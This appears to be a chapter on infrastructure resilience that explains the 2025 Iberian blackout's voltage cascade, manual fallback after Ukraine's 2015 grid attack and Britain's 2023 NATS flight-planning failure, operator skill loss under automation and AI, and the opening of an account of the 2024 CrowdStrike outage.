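Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a line. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place, so operators have to control it locally. Spain's largest lines run at a nominal 400 kilovolts (kV).

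In an alternating-current grid, voltage and current both rise and fall 50 times a second. When they peak together, all the power flows from the generator to the customer. Coils, such as those in motors and transformers, make the current peak later than the voltage, and capacitors make it peak earlier. Some of the power then flows back and forth without doing any work. Engineers call this reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). By convention, coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage, and a shortage lowers it.

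A power line acts as both. It produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage $V$, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current $I$ it carries:

$$Q_{\text{net}} = BV^2 - 3XI^2,$$

where $B$ and $X$ depend on the line's length and construction. A typical 100-kilometre line at 400 kV produces about 64 Mvar. When it carries 600 megawatts it absorbs about 68, so the two nearly cancel. When it carries 200 megawatts it absorbs less than 8, and the remaining 56 push up the voltage. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage around them.

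Operators can absorb surplus reactive power with shunt reactors, large coils that they switch on or off. This is static control, because a reactor does not adjust itself as the voltage changes. Generators can provide dynamic control by continuously absorbing more or less as the voltage changes.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in a set ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. At a ratio of 20 Mvar for every 100 megawatts, for example, plants that cut their output by 500 megawatts would absorb 100 Mvar less, even if the voltage was already too high.

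### From oscillations to collapse

Spain was exporting about 5,000 megawatts that morning, and its voltage had been unusually variable since about 09:00. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a press account of the 472-page report, describes two episodes of oscillation, in which power surged back and forth across the grid. The first began at 12:03 and lasted five minutes, with a swing every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced it to one area of southern Spain, where converters, the power electronics that connect equipment such as solar panels to the grid, were unstable. The second lasted from 12:19 to 12:22, and power surged back and forth between whole regions of the European grid about once every five seconds.

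Large swings can pull regions out of step, so Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol to damp them. They cut exports and reconnected lines inside Spain. The swings died down, but less power was flowing over more lines, and the lightly loaded lines raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low during the oscillations. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a study of the event, describes a trade-off in which measures against oscillations can use up the margin against overvoltage.

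At 12:32 the voltage was still below 420 kV, the usual European limit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants in Spain reduce output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of overvoltage, with 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts begin to disconnect across five provinces |
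| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are now open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The panel's co-leader, Klaus Kaschnitz, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). That was 21 seconds after the transformer near Granada disconnected.

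Each disconnection removed a plant that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more plants disconnected. A rough formula gives the size of each rise:

$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{\Delta Q}{S_k},$$

where $\Delta Q$ is the lost absorption and $S_k$ measures the strength of the grid at that point. Suppose ten plants each absorb 40 Mvar, and $S_k$ is 10,000 megavolt-amperes. Losing one plant raises a 400-kV grid by about 1.6 kV. If the first plant disconnects at 435 kV, the second at 436, the third at 437 and so on, the loss of the first takes the voltage past the second plant's limit, and all ten disconnect in turn. With dynamic control, the nine remaining plants could make up for the first by absorbing about 4.4 Mvar more each, and the cascade would end there.

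### Why the defences failed

Load shedding starts when the frequency falls, and in Spain the frequency fell only after overvoltage had disconnected much of the generation. Disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further, because it reduces the load on the lines and removes motors that absorb reactive power. It can also cut off solar panels on the same local networks.

More inertia would not have prevented the blackout either. The panel's simulations showed that Spain and Portugal would still have lost synchronism, because generation disappeared too quickly. ENTSO-E expects inertia to fall over the next 15 years, which is a real concern, but the 2025 blackout is not an example of the problems this could cause.

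The official scale for grid incidents did not fit this failure, because it counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reprints the panel's classification, which shows that voltage in Spain stayed more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds before the blackout and so did not count as a violation.

Spain also had spare equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of its shunt-reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to switch the rest by hand, which took time to decide on and carry out. The panel found that larger reactive reserves could have prevented the cascade, but reserves that take minutes to connect can't stop a failure that develops in seconds. The premise that regulators require redundancy doesn't account for how quickly spare equipment must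 be connected.

The voltage limits left almost no margin between permitted operation and disconnection. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV at times. Power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so some could disconnect at the highest permitted voltage. Many protection settings did not match the rules or the needs of the grid. Some plants disconnected below the required threshold, and others disconnected instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. As in Ohio in 2003, relays that protected individual pieces of equipment caused the wider system to collapse.

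Conventional power stations should have provided dynamic control, but the rules were weak. A generator's reactive power had to match the required value at least 75 per cent of the time, and several large generators fell short. The rules did not specify how quickly a generator had to respond, and a company that missed the target faced no economic consequence. The incentive premise fails more plainly here than in Texas, where an unprepared owner at least lost sales.

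Renewable plants could have helped too. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation, noted that Spain had long required these plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that capability (EPRI, 2025). The panel's spokespeople explained that regulators had not required plants to use it because overvoltage had never caused a blackout.

There had been warnings, however. A later technical note, EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), describes years in which Spanish voltages repeatedly exceeded their limits and overvoltage protection often disconnected generators and customers. The panel saw similar root causes in a 2024 grid incident in south-east Europe. Spain's voltage problems look like the near misses described earlier, in that the absence of a blackout reassured people more than it should have. ENTSO-E later found that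 overvoltage had also caused a blackout in North Macedonia, as Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026.

### What held, and how supply returned

The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). Only a small area of south-western France near the border was affected, very briefly. Relays on the lines to France detected that the two sides were out of step and separated them within about two seconds. The grid's design contained the failure at the Pyrenees without any operator action.

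Nothing stopped the blackout from spreading to Portugal, where no generator had disconnected before collapse became unavoidable. Lusa's *Iberia power blackout probe recommendations being implemented* (2026) reports that REN, the Portuguese grid company, said the spread was inevitable. Portugal kept its grid below 420 kV but still lost all power because of conditions in Spain.

The blackout was short, but it stopped trains, traffic lights, cash machines and card payments, disrupted communications, and left hospitals relying on backup generators, according to the British grid operator NESO.

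Grid companies restored power by restarting some power stations without outside supply (a black start) and by importing electricity from France and Morocco. By 15:30 eight electrical islands were running in Spain, according to Power Peak Digest. Other black-start attempts failed, including ones in Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, so operators had to energise those regions from neighbouring ones.

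Portugal reconnected to the European grid through Spain at 18:36 (all times are Spanish). Its transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 on 29 April, almost 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's was restored at about 04:00, after about 15.5 hours. Some customers waited longer. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the last supplies returned after around 17 hours.

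Restoration was far quicker than the weeks or months that ERCOT had feared in Texas. Spain and Portugal had mild weather, working fuel supplies and two neighbours with power to spare. Even so, the panel found that some black-start units were hard to start and that solar output beyond the operators' control destabilised the islands. Telephone systems failed at power stations and local network companies, but the main grid companies' systems kept working. Each of these problems would have done more harm on a freezing night.

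### Who was responsible

The panel had no mandate to assign liability, and the parties have used its findings to defend themselves. Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, said that it "did not fail" and that the report showed no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). Red Eléctrica (2025) had earlier argued that its reactors worked correctly but that static equipment could not make up for the dynamic control missing from certain generators.

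The generators point to Red Eléctrica's planning. Much of the technical case for this comes from the EPRI review, which was paid for by Iberdrola and Endesa, two of the largest generators, and disclaims any judgement about blame. It found that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled for 28 April than for any other day recorded in 2025. One generator had dropped out the night before and nobody had replaced it. EPRI also counted more than 100 manual switching actions that morning and warned that so many can leave operators less aware of the state of the grid.

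Both accounts can be true. Red Eléctrica may have scheduled too few generators, and the ones that were running may have done less than they should have. In pv magazine's reading, the panel's report divides responsibility among Red Eléctrica, conventional and renewable power stations, and the rules they all followed.

In the Senate inquiry, the opposition People's Party held the energy minister, Sara Aagesen, and the head of Red Eléctrica's parent company, Beatriz Corredor, directly responsible. Libertad Digital's *Lluvia de expedientes de la CNMC por el apagón* (2026) reported that the party cited recordings in which operators discussed the problems months, weeks and hours beforehand. The governing Socialists called the blackout "multifactorial" and systemic.

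The blackout also raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants, but the government and some experts rejected those doubts, according to Maturana and Blackburn (2026). ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem had been voltage control, not renewables. The evidence mostly supports him, because renewable plants could have steadied the voltage under different rules, though they made the voltage swings worse under the rules Spain had.

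Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, concluded in March 2026 that existing rules and tools could have prevented the blackout. In April it opened a case against Red Eléctrica for a "very serious" infringement in scheduling power stations on the day of the blackout, and 19 cases against power plants, according to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica* (2026). It said the cases did not in themselves establish who had caused the blackout. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that by December there were three very serious cases, against Red Eléctrica's parent Redeia, Iberdrola and ANAT. The CNMC supervises the system whose rules the panel criticised, so it is not a detached judge.

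Some of the dispute may never be settled. Several owners of Spanish power plants told the panel they had no fault records, so the panel could not establish why some of their units had disconnected.

Red Eléctrica could be fined up to €60 million, according to Renascença's *Espanha. Supervisor responsabiliza Red Eléctrica por falha grave no apagão* (2026). That would be about €1.20 for each person who lost power. In December 2026, the CNMC prepared its first fines, for minor infringements, which carry a maximum of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that the regulator expected to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

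### Repairs by late 2026

The panel made 23 recommendations, 13 of them tied to the root causes, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). Power Magazine's itemised list also has 23. Other outlets counted between 17 and 22, perhaps partly because two of the 23 amend recommendations made after the 2024 incident.

The panel's most direct fixes are for generators to use dynamic voltage control wherever possible, for Spain to keep to the 380–420 kV range, and for grid companies to check the protection settings of power plants. The panel also wants defence plans that detect rapid voltage changes, and realistic black-start tests every three years. It wants grid operators and key power stations to have telephones that work for at least 24 hours without the public network. It says the necessary technology already exists.

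Spain has partly made the most important change. A revised rule, Operational Procedure 7.4, allows renewable plants to help control voltage, and solar trade associations said the rule was fully in place by 17 March 2026. Red Eléctrica says Spain has adopted or is adopting many of the other recommendations, and REN says the same of most of them in Portugal. Both companies are describing their own progress, and the panel has no mandate to check it. Its recommendations are also voluntary, as NERC's standards were before the 2003 blackout.

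Other fixes remained unfinished. In October 2026 the CNMC reprimanded Red Eléctrica for poor coordination and opened a review of its protocols, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC apercibe a Red Eléctrica por fallos de coordinación* (2026). The panel wanted new rules to keep small solar systems connected during high voltage. It called for more research into how existing systems behave, because neither grid companies nor local network operators can monitor most of them.

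The panel's spokespeople recommended mandatory voltage control for new power plants but left open whether owners should have to upgrade old ones. After the grid split in 2006, Europe also left the question of upgrading older generators to national rules.

### Too fast for a control room

Human operators were able to save the Texas grid because its failure developed over two hours, but the Spanish grid failed too quickly for them to do the same. According to *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026), the final report concluded that manual voltage control was too slow in the last 38 seconds and that only dynamic control could have limited the voltage. Keeping people in charge of every switch therefore makes a grid less safe in this kind of failure.

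The main remedy is a simple automatic rule. A plant with dynamic control measures the voltage and absorbs reactive power in proportion to the excess:

$$Q_{\text{absorbed}} = k\,(V - V_{\text{target}}).$$

Engineers can choose $k$ in advance and test the response. The response must also come before the relays act, so *The Race between Protection and Control* calculates the reserves a grid needs by their location and response time. Reports differ on how firmly the panel recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors. Power Magazine lists it as a plain recommendation, while Enlit reports that the panel wanted such situations analysed in detail and a common European approach considered where appropriate.

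But automatic equipment also helped cause the blackout. Unstable converters started the first oscillation, fixed-power-factor controls cut the absorption of reactive power when the grid needed it, and badly set relays disconnected plants too early. All acted faster than any operator could. Adding more automatic controllers could create new interactions of the kind Perrow described, especially if many respond to the same voltage at once. The case for automating voltage control therefore depends on fixed rules that engineers can test together. It lends little support to giving wider decisions to an AI system whose responses are harder to predict.

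After the grid collapsed, people were still essential to restoring it. Over the next fifteen hours, operators had to decide which islands to enlarge, how much demand to reconnect at each step and what to do when a black start failed.

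## Manual fallback in Ukraine's grid in 2015 and British air traffic control in 2023

People were essential to restarting the Spanish and Portuguese grids, and they matter even more when automation fails, because staff then have to run the service by hand. Engineers call this manual fallback. In Ukraine in December 2015, staff working manually restored power to every affected customer within about six hours. In Britain in August 2023, manual fallback kept flights safe, but staff could process less than a tenth of the usual number of flight plans, and some passengers waited most of a week to get home.

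### Closing breakers by hand

On 23 December 2015, intruders broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and disconnected substations, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. The American government attributes the attack to the Russian state, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

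Dispatchers could not switch the substations back on from their control rooms because the attack had also damaged the systems they needed. Crews instead drove out, changed the substations from automatic to manual mode and closed the circuit breakers by hand. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reported in January 2016 that restoration took three to six hours. Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies, lost 30 substations from about 15:30 and had reconnected all 80,000 affected customers by 18:56.

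The crews could do this because the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, as E&E News reported in July 2016. Suzanne Spaulding, a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited the people who "got in trucks and knew where to go".

Customers had their power back on the evening of the attack, but the companies took much longer to recover their automation. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) cites a Homeland Security report of 25 February 2016, which found that all three companies were still running their networks under constraints. Manual fallback therefore had to last at least two months.

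A distribution grid is well suited to manual fallback because a closed breaker stays closed. SANS pointed out that losing the control system does not in itself cut off power, which keeps flowing until something opens a breaker. Staff therefore had to visit each substation only once to restore supply. They then had to manage without a central view of the network, which made any new fault riskier.

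The attack was also small enough for the available crews to handle. SANS and E-ISAC rated its effect on Ukraine's power system as low because it affected few of the country's customers and lasted only hours. If a crew needs an hour to reach a substation and switch it back on, ten crews can restore 30 substations in three hours. Forty crews would need 15 hours to restore 600 substations, or 30 hours if the company had halved its field staff because it can switch remotely.

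Marty Edwards, who directed the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, similarly told E&E News that manual control was easier to maintain in one small region than across several states. Three security specialists, Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman, wanted more people and non-programmable backup controls at the most important parts of the American grid. One of them recalled an employee who used to sleep at a substation and change settings when asked. One critic called a return to manual operation "a step backward", and critics said companies should focus on improving software security.

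The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because better security makes an intrusion less likely and manual controls shorten the outage that follows one. A utility that can afford both has no reason to choose between them. But both cost money every year, and a company that expects its security to work will find it easy to cut the crews who operate the manual controls.

### A flight that left before it arrived

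The British failure began with an ordinary flight plan. The main account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel appointed by the Civil Aviation Authority, the aviation regulator. NATS is the company that controls air traffic over the United Kingdom.

On 28 August 2023, an airline filed a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris Orly that complied with international rules. Eurocontrol, the organisation that distributes flight plans in Europe, converted the plan to a European format and added waypoints, the coded positions that define a route. NATS's software then had to find the part of the route that crossed British airspace.

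The software found the entry point and searched for the exit. It correctly rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the plan the airline had filed. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The filed plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, much earlier on the route.

The software calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace long before entering it. The designers had programmed the software to shut down in such a case so that it could not send corrupt data to air traffic controllers. The backup system then took over, received the same flight plan, ran the same program and shut down too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival.

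NATS had foreseen the problem of duplicate names and specified software that could handle them, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed the necessary logic, and testing did not reveal the omission. Both companies told the panel that they could not reasonably have identified this particular flight in advance, because the failure required an unusual combination of waypoints. The software had successfully processed more than 15 million flight plans.

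That record is less reassuring than it sounds. The system processed those plans in only about five years after entering service in 2018. At that rate, a fault that affects one plan in 15 million will stop the system about once every five years.

### What an identical backup is worth

The British shutdown was a common-cause failure, like that of two backup pumps in the same flooded basement. Engineers measure this risk with a number called the beta factor, written $\beta$. It is the fraction of a unit's failures that also disable its twin. If each unit fails with probability $Q$ when needed, the chance that both fail is approximately

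$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta Q + \left[(1-\beta)Q\right]^2.$$

The term $\beta Q$ covers failures with a shared cause, and the squared term covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. If each unit fails once in 1,000 demands and 10 per cent of failures are shared, the calculation is

$$0.1 \times 0.001 + (0.9 \times 0.001)^2 = 0.00010081,$$

or about once in 10,000.

| Share of failures in common | Both units fail about once in |
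|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 demands |
| 1 per cent | 91,000 |
| 10 per cent | 10,000 |
| All | 1,000 |

If 10 per cent of each unit's failures have a shared cause, shared causes account for more than 99 per cent of the double failures. A third identical unit would barely help, because a shared fault would usually disable it too. The money would be better spent on reducing $\beta$, the proportion of failures with a shared cause.

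The British system needs more than one value of $\beta$, because its two halves were well protected from sharing some faults but not others. They were in different rooms and had separate power supplies and data feeds, so a fire or a broken power unit would probably have stopped only one. But they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. A program that fails on a particular input will normally fail on it again, so for this kind of fault $\beta$ is close to 1 and the backup adds almost nothing. In the same way, a software fault disabled both of FirstEnergy's servers in Ohio in 2003.

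NATS said it used different software in the two halves of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but that doing so everywhere would cost too much to develop and test. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic service that did this for flight plans. Using different software would not have brought $\beta$ to zero either, because different products, like different AI models, can share faults.

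Setting the faulty plan aside and continuing with the others would have been less disruptive. NATS replied that the software could not tell whether one plan was faulty or many, and that shutting down was the safest choice. The Civil Aviation Authority panel still thought the design should have isolated the plan. Its case is strong, because Frequentis Comsoft agreed with hindsight that the backup should not have received data that had just stopped the main system. The shutdown was a fail-safe that protected aircraft, but because the system could not keep running without the faulty plan, automatic processing stopped for all of them.

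### Four hours of data and seven terminals

NATS's system always holds processed flight data for the next four hours, so controllers could continue to work from the stored data when the planning software failed. In Perrow's terms, this store loosened the coupling between the planning software and the control room and gave people time to respond.

The stored data becomes less accurate as aircraft change speed, height or route. Staff at the Swanwick control centre therefore used seven terminals to enter corrections by hand. They could handle about 60 plans an hour, while the automatic system handles 700 to 800 at busy times. NATS's other centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, also had terminals, but nobody there had learned to enter a full flight plan.

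NATS had too few staff and terminals to catch up. If plans had kept arriving at 800 an hour while staff entered 60, the backlog would have grown by 740 an hour and reached 2,960 after four hours, about two days of typing at that rate. Airlines also add to the work by changing more plans when a disruption starts. NATS told the panel that it would have to restrict flights after about two hours however much data it had stored.

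British air traffic control began restricting flights at 11:00, more than two hours after the failure. The limit for all British airspace was 360 flights an hour at first, then 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00, with exceptions for some priority flights. Staff concentrated on keeping the data accurate for aircraft already in the air. The Civil Aviation Authority panel found no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure.

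Repairing the system also depended on reaching the right people, which took hours. Because it was a public holiday, the engineer who knew the system in detail was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart. The restart did not help, because the unprocessed flight plan stayed at the front of a queue and stopped the system again each time it was reconnected. Nobody asked the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, for help until more than four hours after the failure. The company estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

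Manual fallback contained the danger to aircraft, but more than 700,000 passengers still suffered cancellations or delays, including about 300,000 whose flights airlines cancelled. When NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03, aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, and the last re-routed journeys did not end until the following weekend.

### Who paid for 28 August

The Civil Aviation Authority panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Airlines bore about £65 million of it, mainly for new flights, hotels and meals. Airports lost several million pounds. The panel could not calculate passengers' losses but thought they were many millions. Passengers could claim reasonable expenses from their airlines, but not the usual fixed compensation of £110 to £520, because the failure counted as an extraordinary circumstance.

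NATS faced a penalty of about £1.8 million, or about 2 per cent of the failure's total cost, plus the cost of the repair. Its penalties depend on minutes of delay, not cancellations, so they understate the harm on days when airlines cancel the most flights. As in Texas, the company best placed to prevent the failure bore very little of its cost.

However, the panel accepted that neither safety nor cost justified keeping enough staff at NATS to do all the software's work by hand. NATS estimated that covering 80 per cent of the automatic capacity manually would take about 200 more people and cost £10.75 million a year. Over ten years that is £107.5 million, more than the estimated total cost of the 2023 failure. The panel identified two equipment failures on this scale between 2011 and 2023, one in 2013 and one in 2023, so the extra staff might not have paid for themselves even if they had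 prevented all the disruption. NATS also argued that so much manual entry would introduce dangerous errors.

The panel was less convinced by NATS's engineering rota. Having a specialist on site at all times would cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year, so the panel suggested having one there only in the busy season. Calling the supplier sooner would have cost almost nothing. The incentive problem probably matters most for modest improvements like these, which would benefit airlines and passengers far more than NATS.

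The panel recommended stronger financial incentives but not full liability, because one large failure could cost NATS a sum out of proportion to its revenue. Britain's railways go further, in that Network Rail, which owns the tracks, compensates train companies for passenger refunds when it is at fault.

NATS quickly installed filters to stop the same kind of flight plan from reaching the software. Preparations for a large failure had improved less. An inquiry into a NATS outage in December 2014 had criticised the industry for not planning jointly for major incidents, and in 2024 the panel was still recommending regular rehearsals.

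### The ironies of automation

Both cases raise the question of whether people can still take over after automation has done the work for years. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that they may not. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants. She observed that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

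Taking manual control requires skills that deteriorate without practice. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. Someone out of practice overshoots, waits to see the result, then corrects it, and may mistake the effects of their own actions for another fault. People usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal operation.

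They also need to understand what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state. An operator who suddenly has to take over has no time for this. General knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people learn it by running the plant and remember best what they use often.

Experiments had found that even motivated people cannot monitor for rare events for much more than half an hour, so plants need automatic alarms. Bainbridge then asked who would notice if the alarms failed. Twenty years later, operators at FirstEnergy in Ohio did not notice that their alarms had failed. People also cannot check a computer's decisions as they happen if it makes them faster than a person could and uses more information.

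She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously instead of degrading gracefully, which is a common engineering goal, because an automatic controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the problem is beyond control. NATS's software did fail obviously, which protected air traffic controllers from bad data but meant that the software stopped completely. An engineer can reduce the conflict between obvious failure and graceful degradation by designing a system that continues at lower capacity and raises a clear alarm.

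Bainbridge was especially concerned about later generations of operators. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, and she reported concern that such plants were "riding on their skills". The Ukrainian crews resembled that first generation, since they had manual controls and knew how to use them. Britain may soon face the problem Bainbridge described. NATS does not expect to replace its flight-planning software until 2030, and by then the staff who understand the old system will have retired, according to the Civil Aviation Authority panel.

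### Evidence from pilots and endoscopists

Airline pilots are a useful test of manual fallback because they fly mostly on automation but must be able to do without it. In a 2014 study in *Human Factors*, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

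The sample was small, but the result suggests that hand skills last longer than Bainbridge feared, while the ability to understand a situation fades sooner. That matters in a control room, where choosing the right switch is usually harder than closing it.

Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues looked at AI more directly in a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4 per cent of the time in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

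If the AI caused this fall, experienced specialists lost about a fifth of their detection rate within months. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI or not, so other changes could explain some of it. For example, the centres performed considerably more colonoscopies in the later period, and the doctors may have been more tired. The margin of error was also wide, from a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

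The size of the effect cannot be carried over to a control room. An endoscopist searches moving images alone, many times a week, with an AI that changes where they look. A grid operator works in a team, with alarms and written procedures, and may go years without a serious emergency. The teamwork and procedures could make skill loss less harmful, but the lack of practice could make it worse. For infrastructure, the study is mainly useful as a warning that skill might decline even when people keep doing the job every day.

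### What drills can preserve

Other industries have long experience of preventing skill loss. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a minimum number of licensed operators for each reactor shift and requires every operator to pass an operating test each year. Operators train for emergencies on simulators of their control rooms. Airline pilots also train regularly in simulators.

Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Operators can use a simple simulator to learn how a plant behaves, but they need a realistic one to develop fast and accurate reactions. She concluded that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

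Practice need not take much staff time. If 20 operators each spend two days a quarter on a simulator, the total is 160 working days a year, less than one full-time job. The simulator and instructors cost extra, but the whole expense is still small for a large utility.

Drills help less with failures they don't cover. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the pilots had not trained in manual flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, though the fault was known. Bainbridge proposed training people in general problem-solving methods, since nobody can rehearse an unknown fault.

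Drills also cannot replace missing people or equipment. More practice might have made staff at Swanwick's seven terminals somewhat faster, but at their actual pace they would have needed about 75 terminals to reach 80 per cent of normal capacity. Simulator training would not have helped Ukrainian crews if their substations had lacked manual controls. Automation saves money partly by removing spare staff and old equipment, so a company can keep its remaining operators highly skilled and still lose the ability to run the system by hand. A regulator that wants manual fallback therefore has to specify how much service the fallback must sustain and for how long, as well as how often staff must train.

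### Deciding what people should control

Some failures leave no time for people to intervene, as with Spain's hand-switched reactors in 2025. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) therefore proposes dividing authority by task. The paper covers AI in critical infrastructure, especially AI that controls robots and other physical equipment.

| Arrangement | What people do | Suggested use |
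|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation, within fixed safety limits | Balancing a grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and override if necessary | Steady operation and predicting maintenance needs |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action before it happens | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and priorities | Crises and disaster recovery |

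The division by speed is sensible and fits the European grid splits, where relays had to act at once and people reconnected the islands afterwards. One reason Sharma and Pursiainen give for leaving crises to people is that AI learns from past data and may behave unpredictably in a situation unlike any in that data. They acknowledge that people also make worse decisions under stress.

Sharma and Pursiainen's framework has not yet been tested in practice, and Bainbridge's argument reveals a difficulty with it. The framework leaves restoration and crises, the rarest and hardest tasks, to people, while AI would do the routine work through which people learn how the system behaves. The "on the loop" arrangement also depends on someone noticing a rare AI mistake after long periods without one. Sharma and Pursiainen call for substantial investment in simulation, exercises and operator experience,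 but they do not calculate how much practice would be enough.

Official advice supports this. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advised operators of industrial systems to keep people involved in important decisions, and warned that reliance on AI could erode the skills staff need when it fails. The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems, including those used as safety components in electricity supply, to design them for human oversight, and will require that competent, trained people oversee them.

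It is easier to grant and audit an operator's formal authority to override an AI system than to establish that the operator can use it, because someone can hold the right certificate and still be unable to run the service without the AI. A company could measure that ability by turning the AI off for a few planned hours each month and recording how much service its staff can maintain. The tests would have to start at quiet times with the automation ready to resume, so the results would somewhat overstate how well staff would cope in a real failure, but such tests would still have revealed that nobody at Prestwick could enter a full flight plan.

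## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 and the protection that varied systems give

The backup for Britain's flight-planning software failed in 2023 because it ran the same program as the main system. On 19 July 2024 a similar weakness disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. All of them ran Falcon, a security product from the American company CrowdStrike, and had received the same faulty file. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some television channels went off the air.

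A monoculture is the use of one product or model in so many places that one fault hits all of them. Variety among systems limited the damage in 2024, but it protects less than it would if systems failed independently, because separately built systems often share faults. AI could weaken this protection further by making systems more alike.

### One field too many

Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows that controls the hardware and every other program. Windows closes an ordinary program that makes a fatal error, but it halts the whole machine when a component in the kernel makes one, because carrying on could corrupt data.

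CrowdStrike tests new versions of Falcon extensively, and in 2024 customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends Falcon small content files that describe newly discovered attack methods, and customers could not delay these.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a feature added in February 2024. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20. Testing did not reveal the mismatch because every test file had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so Falcon never had to read the missing value. The content files CrowdStrike released for this feature in April worked for the same reason.

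The failure on 19 July took four steps.

1. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a content file that required a specific value in the 21st field.
2. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the file, because it assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values.
3. On each customer's machine, Falcon supplied 20 values and then tried to read another from beyond the end of the list.
4. The attempt caused a memory error in the kernel, and Windows crashed.

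A one-line check of the list's length would have prevented the crash. Loading the file on one test machine would probably have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike also had no staged rollout for these files, so they went to all customers at once. If it had sent this file to 1 per cent of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and CrowdStrike would soon have noticed that they had stopped reporting.

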